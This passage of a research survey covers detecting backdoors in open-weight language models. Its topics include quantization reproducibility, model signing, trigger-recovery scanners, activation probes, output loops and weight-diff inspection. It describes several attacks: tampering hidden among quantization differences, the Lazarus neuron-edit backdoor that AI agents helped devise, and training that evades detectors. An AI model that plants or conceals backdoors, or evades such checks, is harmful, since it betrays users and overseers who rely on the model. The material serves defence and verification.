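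These details matter because the conversion involves rounding. The software divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some processors multiply and add in a single step, while others round after each operation. This tiny difference can change which scale the software chooses, so two honest people can convert the same weights and get different files.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files made from four Qwen models. They recreated one using only the information on the models' pages, and seven on an ordinary PC processor when they also supplied the exact format of each matrix and the right software setting. Some conversions also use a file of statistics about which weights matter most. They could not recreate one such file even with the same text and software version, so the publisher would have to supply it.

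One setting in the conversion software removed the differences between the two types of computer tested, with almost no loss of quality. The leading conversion program had not made that setting the default by September 2026.

A file that closely matches the expected one may still have been tampered with. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide up to about two million small, scattered changes among the differences that legitimate conversions produce. A targeted change can be much smaller. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers for one token, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

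Nor is it enough to recalculate a random part of the file. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and the user checks k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is:

```
P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)
```

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. In a very large file with ten altered blocks, checking 1% of the blocks would find at least one altered block about 10% of the time. A 95% chance of finding one would require checking about 26% of the blocks, or 95% of them if only one were altered.

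The volunteer who converted the law practice's model could sign the finished GGUF file. The signature would identify the volunteer, but as Liu and Tsai point out, someone who had added a backdoor during conversion could also produce a valid signature. An exact match with an independent conversion would rule out such a backdoor. It would not detect one that was already in the original weights, including one that an attacker designed to appear only after quantization.

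### Adoption and official guidance

Some large companies have started signing their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. A signature protects users only if it is checked. Software can do this automatically, and Red Hat includes such software in one of its products, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that checking at download was still a manual step.

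Recent figures for all of Hugging Face are harder to find. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That study predates OpenSSF Model Signing and measured signatures on individual changes to a repository, so it is only a rough guide to current practice. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of watermarks, lineage tests or proof of training, though the developers may have used some without reporting them.

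In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, advised organisations to verify the integrity and provenance of any AI model they acquire, and to test it before use. The same year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommended using hashes and digital signatures to confirm where each part of an AI system came from. The advice is sound but hard to follow for a quantized model whose maker recorded almost nothing. According to SANS, CISA has also responded to attacks on software build systems by urging organisations to examine their logs and replace every password or key those systems can reach.

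In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), the Microsoft researchers who backdoored an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, want hubs to show users a model's provenance, and whether anyone has audited it, before they can download it. They also suggest that customers ask vendors for the name of the base model, a list of changes and evidence of any audit. The law practice could ask the contract-review firm for these in one email, but a volunteer with an anonymous account might never reply.

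### Popularity, brand and country of origin

Without good records, people rely on other signs of trust, such as a model's popularity, but Zeng and colleagues write that "popularity is not evidence of safety". A popular model has more users who might notice and report crude malware or obviously bad answers. However, a model with a rarely triggered backdoor could behave normally for almost all of a million users. Laufer and colleagues also suggest that people tend to choose models that are already popular and well documented, so a high download count may itself attract more downloads.

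A well-known brand is a better reason for trust. An established company has a reputation to lose and usually has staff who can investigate a report, and Zeng and colleagues recommend official releases for users who have the choice. But the company's name is a reason to trust only the files it released itself. A stranger's fine-tuned version of a famous model has the famous name in its title, but the company hasn't checked it. Miasma also showed that attackers can publish through a respected company's own systems.

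The concern about a model's country of origin is mostly that its government may be able to force the developer to plant a backdoor or keep quiet about one. An army or a power company has good reason to consider this before relying on a rival country's model. For these customers, the possible harm may justify avoiding the model even without evidence of a backdoor.

But the original developer's country doesn't show who changed the weights afterwards. A firm or a criminal in any country can fine-tune a model from another. Mada's cheap adapters worked equally well on models from China, Canada and the United States. There are no confirmed cases from any country, so there are also no rates to compare. A buyer who rejects every Chinese model avoids one possible source of pressure on the developer, but still has to find out who produced the file they plan to run.

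## What running tests on a model can reveal

A downloader who can't establish a model's history can still run it and see what it does. But a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, and the tester doesn't know which inputs are the exceptions.

### Why benchmarks pass a backdoored model

A benchmark, or fixed set of scored tasks, measures only the model's ordinary behaviour unless one of the tasks happens to contain the trigger.

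In 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three common benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the differences in accuracy were mostly close to zero. Scores varied more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Some backdoored models scored about 7.5 points lower than the clean ones, and others scored up to 10 points higher.

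The backdoored models were also easier to trick into answering harmful requests, even without the trigger. Crude fine-tuning can therefore leave side effects that a tester could notice. But the tester would need a clean version of the same fine-tuned model for comparison, which the law practice doesn't have. Hughes and colleagues also doubt that anyone would put models with such obvious side effects into use, so the backdoors that matter probably have fewer side effects.

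### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from some source, and the model misbehaves on a share p of the inputs from that source. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.1%. This means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such series of tests.

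The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Mada's backdoored coding models passed all 328 prompts that didn't involve the Linux kernel. A tester with only those prompts would have calculated a bound of 3/328, or 0.9%, even though the models inserted the marker every time they repaired kernel code. That bound would have been correct for code from other projects, but a kernel developer could not have relied on it.

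A tester who chooses inputs at random needs about 3/(f × s) of them for a 95% chance of triggering a backdoor's payload at least once, where f is the share of inputs that contain the trigger and s is the share of those that produce the payload. If the backdoor always works and its trigger is a topic that comes up in one request in 100, the tester needs about 300 inputs. If the trigger is instead the name of a company that appears in one contract in 50,000, lawyers testing the model would need about 150,000 contracts. They would also have to notice the payload, which could be as hard to spot as a missing penalty clause.

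Choosing test inputs deliberately is much more efficient than drawing more at random. Mada recommends testing a model in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. Testing on one kernel file would have exposed his backdoors, provided someone read the whole patch. The law practice could test the model on contracts that involve its largest clients and their main opponents, using answers a lawyer has already checked by hand.

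Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) demonstrates that a model's behaviour can differ with the hardware it runs on, so testers should use the system where the model will run. Later changes to the weights can also alter its behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) made models that behaved well until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. If the law practice fine-tunes its model on its own documents, it should repeat the tests afterwards.

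### Looking for a trigger nobody has described

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Modern language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 sequences of five tokens.

Searching single tokens for a trigger is feasible. Hughes and colleagues attached thousands of candidates to harmful requests and counted how often each model complied. In most of their models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The search showed that the model was easy to manipulate but did not identify the backdoor.

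Researchers also tried prompt optimisation, in which software repeatedly adjusts a string to make the unwanted output more likely. It found strings that produced the output, but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.

In all of these searches, the tester must know what the payload is. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because every language model is full of harmless conditional rules. For example, the words "Respond Spanish" change a model's output dramatically, but nobody would call them a backdoor. A tester who looked for any phrase with a large effect would find too many harmless ones.

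### Making the model leak its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, describes a scanner released in February 2026 that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce parts of the data used to plant the backdoor.

Language models memorise some of their training examples. The scanner gives the model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model generates the kind of text that usually follows. This is often a training example, including the request and the response.

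The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. For example, it can always take the most probable token or sometimes allow less likely ones. The scanner uses many settings because the model also leaks clean examples, and a single setting might produce only those.

Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the idea on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, by comparing the 6,120 leaked texts with the examples used in fine-tuning. The texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and covered a wider range of them. Across the five model families they backdoored with a fixed phrase as the payload, between 54% and 95% of leaked texts contained the trigger on average, probably because every poisoned example contained the same trigger while the rest of the text varied. The trigger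 can leak without the payload. In the Llama models, the trigger appeared in 68% of leaked texts and the payload in fewer than 1%.

The scanner next searches these texts for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The fragments from the largest group become the candidates, a list short enough for the scanner to test one by one.

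### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and takes three measurements.

A trigger can change a model's attention, which is how much each token draws on earlier ones. In an ordinary prompt, later tokens draw on earlier ones throughout the text. When a trigger comes before the prompt, its tokens draw mostly on each other, and the prompt's tokens draw very little on them. A chart of attention between tokens then shows two separate triangles. The model seems to process the trigger almost independently of the request, which makes sense if the payload is the same whatever the user asks. The pattern is weaker when the payload is insecure code, because the model still has to use the request to write the program.

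Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

```
H = − Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)
```

Here p(y) is the probability of each possible token y. H is about 10 bits if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and close to zero if one token has nearly all the probability. A request for an unusual description of the sky normally leaves many tokens plausible, so a candidate that makes the output almost certain is suspicious.

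The last measurement is how much a candidate trigger changes the model's output. The scanner records the model's normal response to a prompt, then calculates how probable that response would be with the candidate placed before the prompt. A working trigger makes the normal response very unlikely.

A weighted sum combines the three:

```
score(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x) ]
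```

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate x, H is the average entropy of the output, and D is the logarithm of the normal response's probability, adjusted for length and vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A trigger should make all three terms low. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on 24 simple, unrelated questions about subjects such as capital cities and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike.

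This procedure partly addresses the objection about harmless rules. A phrase like "Respond Spanish" would have a large effect, but the scanner would test it only if it kept appearing in the leaked texts.

### Why an approximate trigger is enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because a model trained without near misses often responds to part of it.

In two of the small Gemma models, the scanner recovered little more than half of the trigger, but that fragment still set off the payload on every test prompt. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the planted trigger but a punctuation mark, and it also worked every time. The Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear connection between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or training method.

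Some backdoored models also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, so a scanner can detect the backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. An attacker could remove this weakness by training the model to ignore inexact versions. The scanner would then need to recover the trigger much more precisely.

### What the scanner found

The main tests used 41 models whose payload was a fixed phrase and six trained to write insecure code. Two of the 41 were demonstration models from Hugging Face, and Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the other backdoors.

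| Payload | Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
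| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed phrase, the scanner found 36 of 41 models, or 88%. It found 16 of the 17 in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights, 9 of the 12 made with ordinary LoRA adapters, and 11 of the 12 made with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen base weights with fewer digits to save memory. A lower detection rate for adapters would matter because they are the cheapest way to plant a backdoor, but these groups are too small to show whether the rate is lower.

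In two of the five failures, the list of fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. The payload was an insult, so a person reading the list might have become suspicious even though the model passed the automatic test.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 20,000 false alarms on a hub with 2 million models, though a company checking a handful of models before using them would rarely see one.

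Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods on four of the model families. BAIT, which is designed to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, detected a smaller share of the backdoored models than their own method did in the three families where BAIT finished within a day. ICLScan, which has to be given the payload, detected fewer than their method in all four.

### Weaker evidence on insecure code

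The scanner found five of the six models that produced insecure code, a more realistic payload than an insult. The strings it recovered led to insecure code on 45% to 90% of test prompts. Four of the strings contained much or nearly all of the trigger. The fifth looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The test covered six versions of two models, which is a small sample. Fine-tuning had changed all the weights in each version, so the test included no adapters. In the final step, the scanner ran a code analysis program on the output instead of comparing answers, and flagged the model if the share of vulnerable code more than doubled. The researchers also adjusted the three signs so that attention counted for more and entropy for less.

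The scanner therefore needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the general type of payload. If the law practice ran the scanner's fixed-phrase version on a model that omits penalty clauses, the answers to questions about capital cities might not change, so someone would have to write a test for contracts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers could add such scoring methods, and the need for them supports part of Hughes and colleagues' argument that a defender must know what the attacker wants.

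Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through a website or programming interface. It may also miss some types of backdoor, including triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images.

### When the trigger is an idea

All the triggers in Microsoft's tests were fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a concept as the trigger. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to respond with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A calm question about the books did not trigger the quotation.

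In a test of whether this model would leak its training data, only one of 512 short outputs generated without a request was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the payload.

This was only a partial trial of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used a single decoding setting and didn't run the later steps. But the scanner would probably struggle here because, as with other topic triggers, the poisoned examples share no string for the model to memorise or for the search to find.

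Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, looks for the trigger's subject instead of its wording. The tester takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it until its activations closely match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The anchor therefore learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which they differ:

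```
training:  minimise the average of  Σₗ | r_l(x) − s_l(x) |²
score:     d(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos( r_l(x), s_l(x) ) ]
```

Here s_l(x) and r_l(x) are the activations of the suspect and the retrained anchor at layer l for the last token of prompt x. Lineage tests use the same cosine similarity on weights. If the activations point in the same direction at every layer, d(x) is zero.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Another AI model wrote the prompts. Its instructions did not mention any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger. According to the researchers, the suspect model must compute whether a prompt meets its trigger condition,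 and some of the same computation occurs on similar prompts. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could guess the trigger's subject and then try more specific prompts.

The method also gave useful results on other backdoors. One model favoured redistributive policies only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. High-scoring groups included questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer, which each pointed to one half of the condition. Two other models were triggered by an arbitrary string, so no prompt could be close to the trigger in meaning. Even so, requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

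The researchers looked for signs of political censorship in unmodified Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models. Topics politically sensitive in China ranked first among all the groups for Qwen, but the signal for DeepSeek was weaker. They point out that a result like this can't show whether a developer intended the behaviour.

The output is a ranking of the 518 groups, so about 26 of them would fall in the highest 5% even in a clean model. A person has to decide whether those groups are evidence of hidden behaviour. Each check also requires fine-tuning a whole model, and all the suspect models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights.

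An attacker who knew about the method could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the most successful version still produced the payload in 48% of triggered cases, down from 100%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. Stronger pressure moved the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues rightly conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor, but some attackers would accept a 48% success rate if a tester who read only the top 30 groups would miss the backdoor's subject.

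### Activation probes and the inputs they need

Activations can also show whether a particular prompt is about to set off a backdoor. In April 2024 Anthropic built simple detectors, called probes, for the models from its Sleeper Agents study. It gave a model two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction, and the probe measured how far any new prompt's activations pointed that way:

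```
d = h(no) − h(yes)
score(x) = h(x) · d
```

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of a text, taken from one of the middle layers. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Yet before the model had produced any output, the probe separated coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing would give 50%.

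The same method found no such separation in the original model without the backdoor. But Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. The triggered prompts evidently produced very different activations, and many directions could detect the difference. Anthropic suggested that this might be partly an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors.

A probe scores one prompt at a time. If the prompt doesn't set off the backdoor, the model's activations are those of an ordinary request, and the probe has nothing to detect. Anthropic could measure the probe's accuracy because it knew the trigger and could put it in the test prompts. Someone who downloads a model can build a probe just as easily, but doesn't have prompts that activate the backdoor, so can't tell which score should raise an alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have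 such prompts.

Matsuoka therefore treats finding a trigger and recognising when a model turns malicious as different problems. Probes address the second, so they are better suited to watching a model in use than to checking it beforehand. He also warns that the signal may not appear in other model families, or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

### Letting the model find its own trigger

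A tester who has no triggering prompt can try to get the model to write one. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used each response as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The method doesn't require access to the weights, because the tester only sends text and reads the replies.

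The tests covered six backdoored models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts for each. The loops set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Sending the same prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one combination, in which the user asked for help with lost credentials, a subject close to some of the triggers.

A tester needs only one loop per model to succeed. If each starting prompt has a chance π of exposing the backdoor and the loops are independent, the chance that at least one of N prompts will do so is:

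```
P = 1 − (1 − π)^N
```

If each prompt independently has a 5% chance of revealing the hidden behaviour, 20 prompts have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. In the experiment, the loops exposed five of the six models but never Gemma 3, and Hasan and Hossain could only guess why.

The test also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and in the other it was making up a science-fiction story. Hasan and Hossain report this as two errors in 1,185 steps, or 0.17%. That the test wrongly flagged one of six clean models is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a model. Stopping after four steps would have removed both errors, kept all five detections and cut the number of queries by 60%. However, the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested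 on new models.

The loops seem to work for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. The model's reply takes the place of a user's message, and the model gradually starts writing text like the user messages in its training data. One Mistral model began with a coffee recipe, moved on to asking what the user needed, and then requested a key for a payment account. That request was close enough to a trigger that the model produced the payload at the next step.

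This explanation is also the main reason for caution about the results. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so most of the user messages the models had learned from were triggers. Hasan and Hossain consider 1% to 3% realistic for an attack, and acknowledge that the loops might work much less well at those levels. Their payloads were also explicit labels naming the type of attack, which a keyword search could recognise. If a loop reached the trigger of a subtler backdoor, the model might give a slightly wrong answer about a contract, which a tester would notice only if they knew the right answer.

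## What inspecting the weights can reveal

A test prompt normally exposes a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. But the weights that produce the payload are always in the file, so someone inspecting it could in principle find them without knowing the trigger or even running the model. However, they are hard to pick out from billions of others.

### Subtracting the base model

If the base model is public, an inspector can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version:

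```
ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)
```

The result is the weight difference, which contains everything fine-tuning changed and nothing else. For the law practice's model, that means whatever the contract-review firm taught it, plus any hidden rule.

A matrix with millions of entries is still unreadable, so inspectors usually break it into simpler parts with a method called singular value decomposition:

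```
ΔW = σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + σ₃·u₃·v₃ᵀ + ...
```

Each v is a pattern in the input to that matrix. When the pattern is present, the change pushes the matrix's output in the direction of the matching u, with strength σ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few u's are the main directions of the change.

An inspector can translate a direction into words if the matrix writes to the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the residual stream with a stored list of numbers for that token. The same comparison works for u:

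```
score(t) = e_t · u
```

Here e_t is the stored list for token t. This part of the change most affects the tokens with the highest scores. If someone had trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top. The sign of u is arbitrary, so a large score, positive or negative, shows that the change affects a token but not whether it makes the token more likely.

### A one-page summary for an AI reviewer

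*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether an AI model could find a backdoor from lists like these. In the test scenario, a company trusts its base model and pays a supplier to fine-tune it for writing code. With the main backdoor, a phrase in the prompt makes the model write code that contacts a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of the correct one ending in ".test".

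A fixed script turns the weight difference into a page with two tables. The first lists 40 tokens that score highly along the main directions of change. These directions capture only part of the change, so the second table covers one component in full, the MLP in the last layer. For each token in a few sample answers, the script calculates what this MLP adds to the residual stream before and after fine-tuning, then lists the five tokens that gain most. On one backdoored model's page, "invalid" gains most where the model is about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes made for comparison had "invalid" among its top five there. Most of the backdoored model's other rows contain punctuation and fragments of code.

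OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, six sample tasks and a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tuning did something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

The tests used Gemma 3 270M, one of Google's smallest models, which Bulut fine-tuned about 1,500 times. Astra flagged 40 of the 47 models with the main backdoor (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the new address, Astra flagged none of the 47. When the same number of other rows were deleted instead, it flagged 41, so the verdicts depended on the evidence from the weights.

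Detection became harder as the share of poisoned training data fell. Astra flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut did not test lower shares, which a careful attacker might prefer.

### Why the reviewer needs a brief

A weight difference shows what changed, but not whether anyone authorised the change. For example, a company moving its servers may retrain its model to write the new address, and the resulting weights could look much like those of a backdoored model.

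Bulut therefore had Astra review the same 47 models with different briefs. Astra flagged only one model when the brief said that the change to ".invalid" was intended, but 42 when the brief allowed a change to a different ending. The brief has to be accurate, but it can also permit too much, because the page shows a payload but never its trigger. Once a brief allows the new address, the reviewer can't tell whether the model always uses it or does so only when a secret phrase appears.

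The lawyers could write a brief saying that their model should answer questions about contracts better and do nothing else. It would probably help less than Bulut's did, because a rule that hides penalty clauses would affect the same legal vocabulary as the legitimate training, whereas ".invalid" did not belong in the code.

### What simpler methods found

Most of the work of finding a backdoor is done in preparing the page that Astra reads. Bulut also wrote a short program that searches the same page for a new word inside a web address. Like Astra, it flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across a wider set of reviews, balanced accuracy was 92.8% for Astra and 88.8% for the program, a difference that could be due to chance. Astra adapted better to a larger model, a version of Gemma with 1 billion weights. It flagged all nine backdoored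 models and none of the 27 clean ones, while the program wrongly flagged 17 clean ones.

Comparing token probabilities exposed even more backdoored models than the weight summary did. Software runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the six sample tasks with their correct answers, then lists the tokens that are at least twice as likely under the fine-tuned model. This takes 12 passes through a model and doesn't require the trigger. Using this list instead of the weight summary, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. The method works because the backdoor slightly raises the probability of "invalid" even on ordinary tasks, where the model still writes the right address. A benchmark would miss this change because it scores only the finished text.

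With 47 models, the gap between 46 and 40 could be chance, but the gap on LoRA adapters could not. Astra found none of the 48 backdoored adapters using the weight summary and 41 using the output comparison. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the summary's table for the last MLP was empty. This failure is a weakness of one summary and doesn't prove that backdoors can't be found in adapter weights.

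The summary worked poorly on payloads it was not designed for. Astra found 14 of 16 models that switched to another unusual ending and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address. It found 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Bulut also asked a different AI model to invent harmful rules, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that learned them.

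### Detectors trained on examples of backdoored adapters

Other researchers train a classifier on many clean and backdoored adapters to tell them apart. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a detector of this type and a collection of 13,300 adapters for testing it. The detector feeds an adapter's weights into a neural network, which uses a lot of memory. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a much smaller method that uses a few statistics of the weight difference.

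Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, chose something in between. Their detector decomposes the change to each attention head separately and summarises it in 16 numbers. One of them measures how much of the change lies along a single direction:

```
C = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + ...)
```

C is close to 1 if one direction dominates. The researchers expected a backdoor to leave a narrower, more concentrated change than training without one, because a backdoor has to override the model's normal behaviour in a very specific situation. A simple statistical model then combines the numbers from all the heads into one score.

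They measured success by AUROC, as Anthropic did for its probes. The results depended heavily on how closely the test adapters resembled the training ones:

| Adapters in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same attacks and adapter types as in training | 0.999 |
| One of four text attacks left out of training (average) | 0.943 |
| A backdoor in an instruction-following model, left out of training | 0.635 |
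| A type of adapter left out of training (AdaLoRA) | 0.263 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so on AdaLoRA the detector mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. In the test with four text attacks, PEFTGuard averaged 0.840 and the smaller method averaged 0.468. But Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, so it might have done better with more time.

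A hub could run a detector like this on every adapter it hosts with little compute, and without giving it a trigger or brief. But the published accuracy figures rely on knowing how many of the tested adapters had backdoors, which a hub wouldn't know. Someone would still have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm and measure its false positive rate.

### A backdoor in a handful of neurons

An inspector can subtract the base model's weights only if they know which base model was used. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether an inspector without a clean copy for comparison could find the edits they had made to an agent model's neurons.

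The Lazarus attack is so named because it revives neurons that contribute almost nothing to a model's normal output. The attacker rewrites a few of these neurons in the last MLP, roughly one for each token of the payload, so that they stay inactive on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, they activate one after another, each making the model more likely to output its token.

Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, too, AI agents planted backdoors by rewriting nearly inactive neurons. In an agent model with 8 billion weights, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a layer made the model predict the full payload in at least 98.8% of triggered cases. Zeng and colleagues measured this on recorded tasks, not with an agent acting freely. A larger Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit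 and 37 after, a drop most users would not notice.

To test detection, the researchers used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 public ones that they had not edited. Two AI models each inspected every checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. They could examine the weights and run the model, but had no information about the attack.

| AI auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
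|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra and Opus rarely flagged an unedited model, but Astra never declared any model clean, so a buyer could not have used it to approve a download. Opus did declare some models clean, including 47 that had been edited. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different scanner, which identified four of five backdoored files but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious".

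Zeng and colleagues then built a faster detector that needs no AI auditor. It scores each neuron in the last MLP on five measures, such as how unusual the size of its weights is and how closely its output points towards a single token. Two of the measures came from AI agents' analyses of the edited models, and the other three came from the mathematics of the attack. The two from the agents alone caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints but also flagged 32.3% of clean ones. Using all five lowered the false positive rate to 9.7% with the same detection rate.

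These percentages come from a small test, in which the detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints were variations on six edits, two types of trigger in each of three base models. The researchers split the checkpoints into training and test sets at random, so the detector had probably trained on checkpoints very similar to those in the test. They acknowledge that they tested it only on this family of edits. A backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning spreads over many more weights and might leave no unusual neuron.

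Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing the model's weights with those of the base model, if it is available. Fine-tuning and quantization change most weights slightly, whereas their edit changes a few by a lot.

### When the attacker knows the detector

"Model diffing" compares a fine-tuned model with its base, using their weights, their activations on ordinary text, or their output probabilities. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested all three methods on the same backdoors and then tried to evade these methods.

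They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat an insult, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, and they also trained a second version of every backdoor that was meant to hide from some of the methods, which gave 12 cases. Each method ranked 72,558 words and word fragments, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that named the behaviour.

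The plain weight comparison described above put such a word in its top ten in only 2 of the 12 cases. One reason is that it treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it reached the output unchanged, although every later layer may transform it. Petrowitsch and colleagues corrected for this with a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final one:

```
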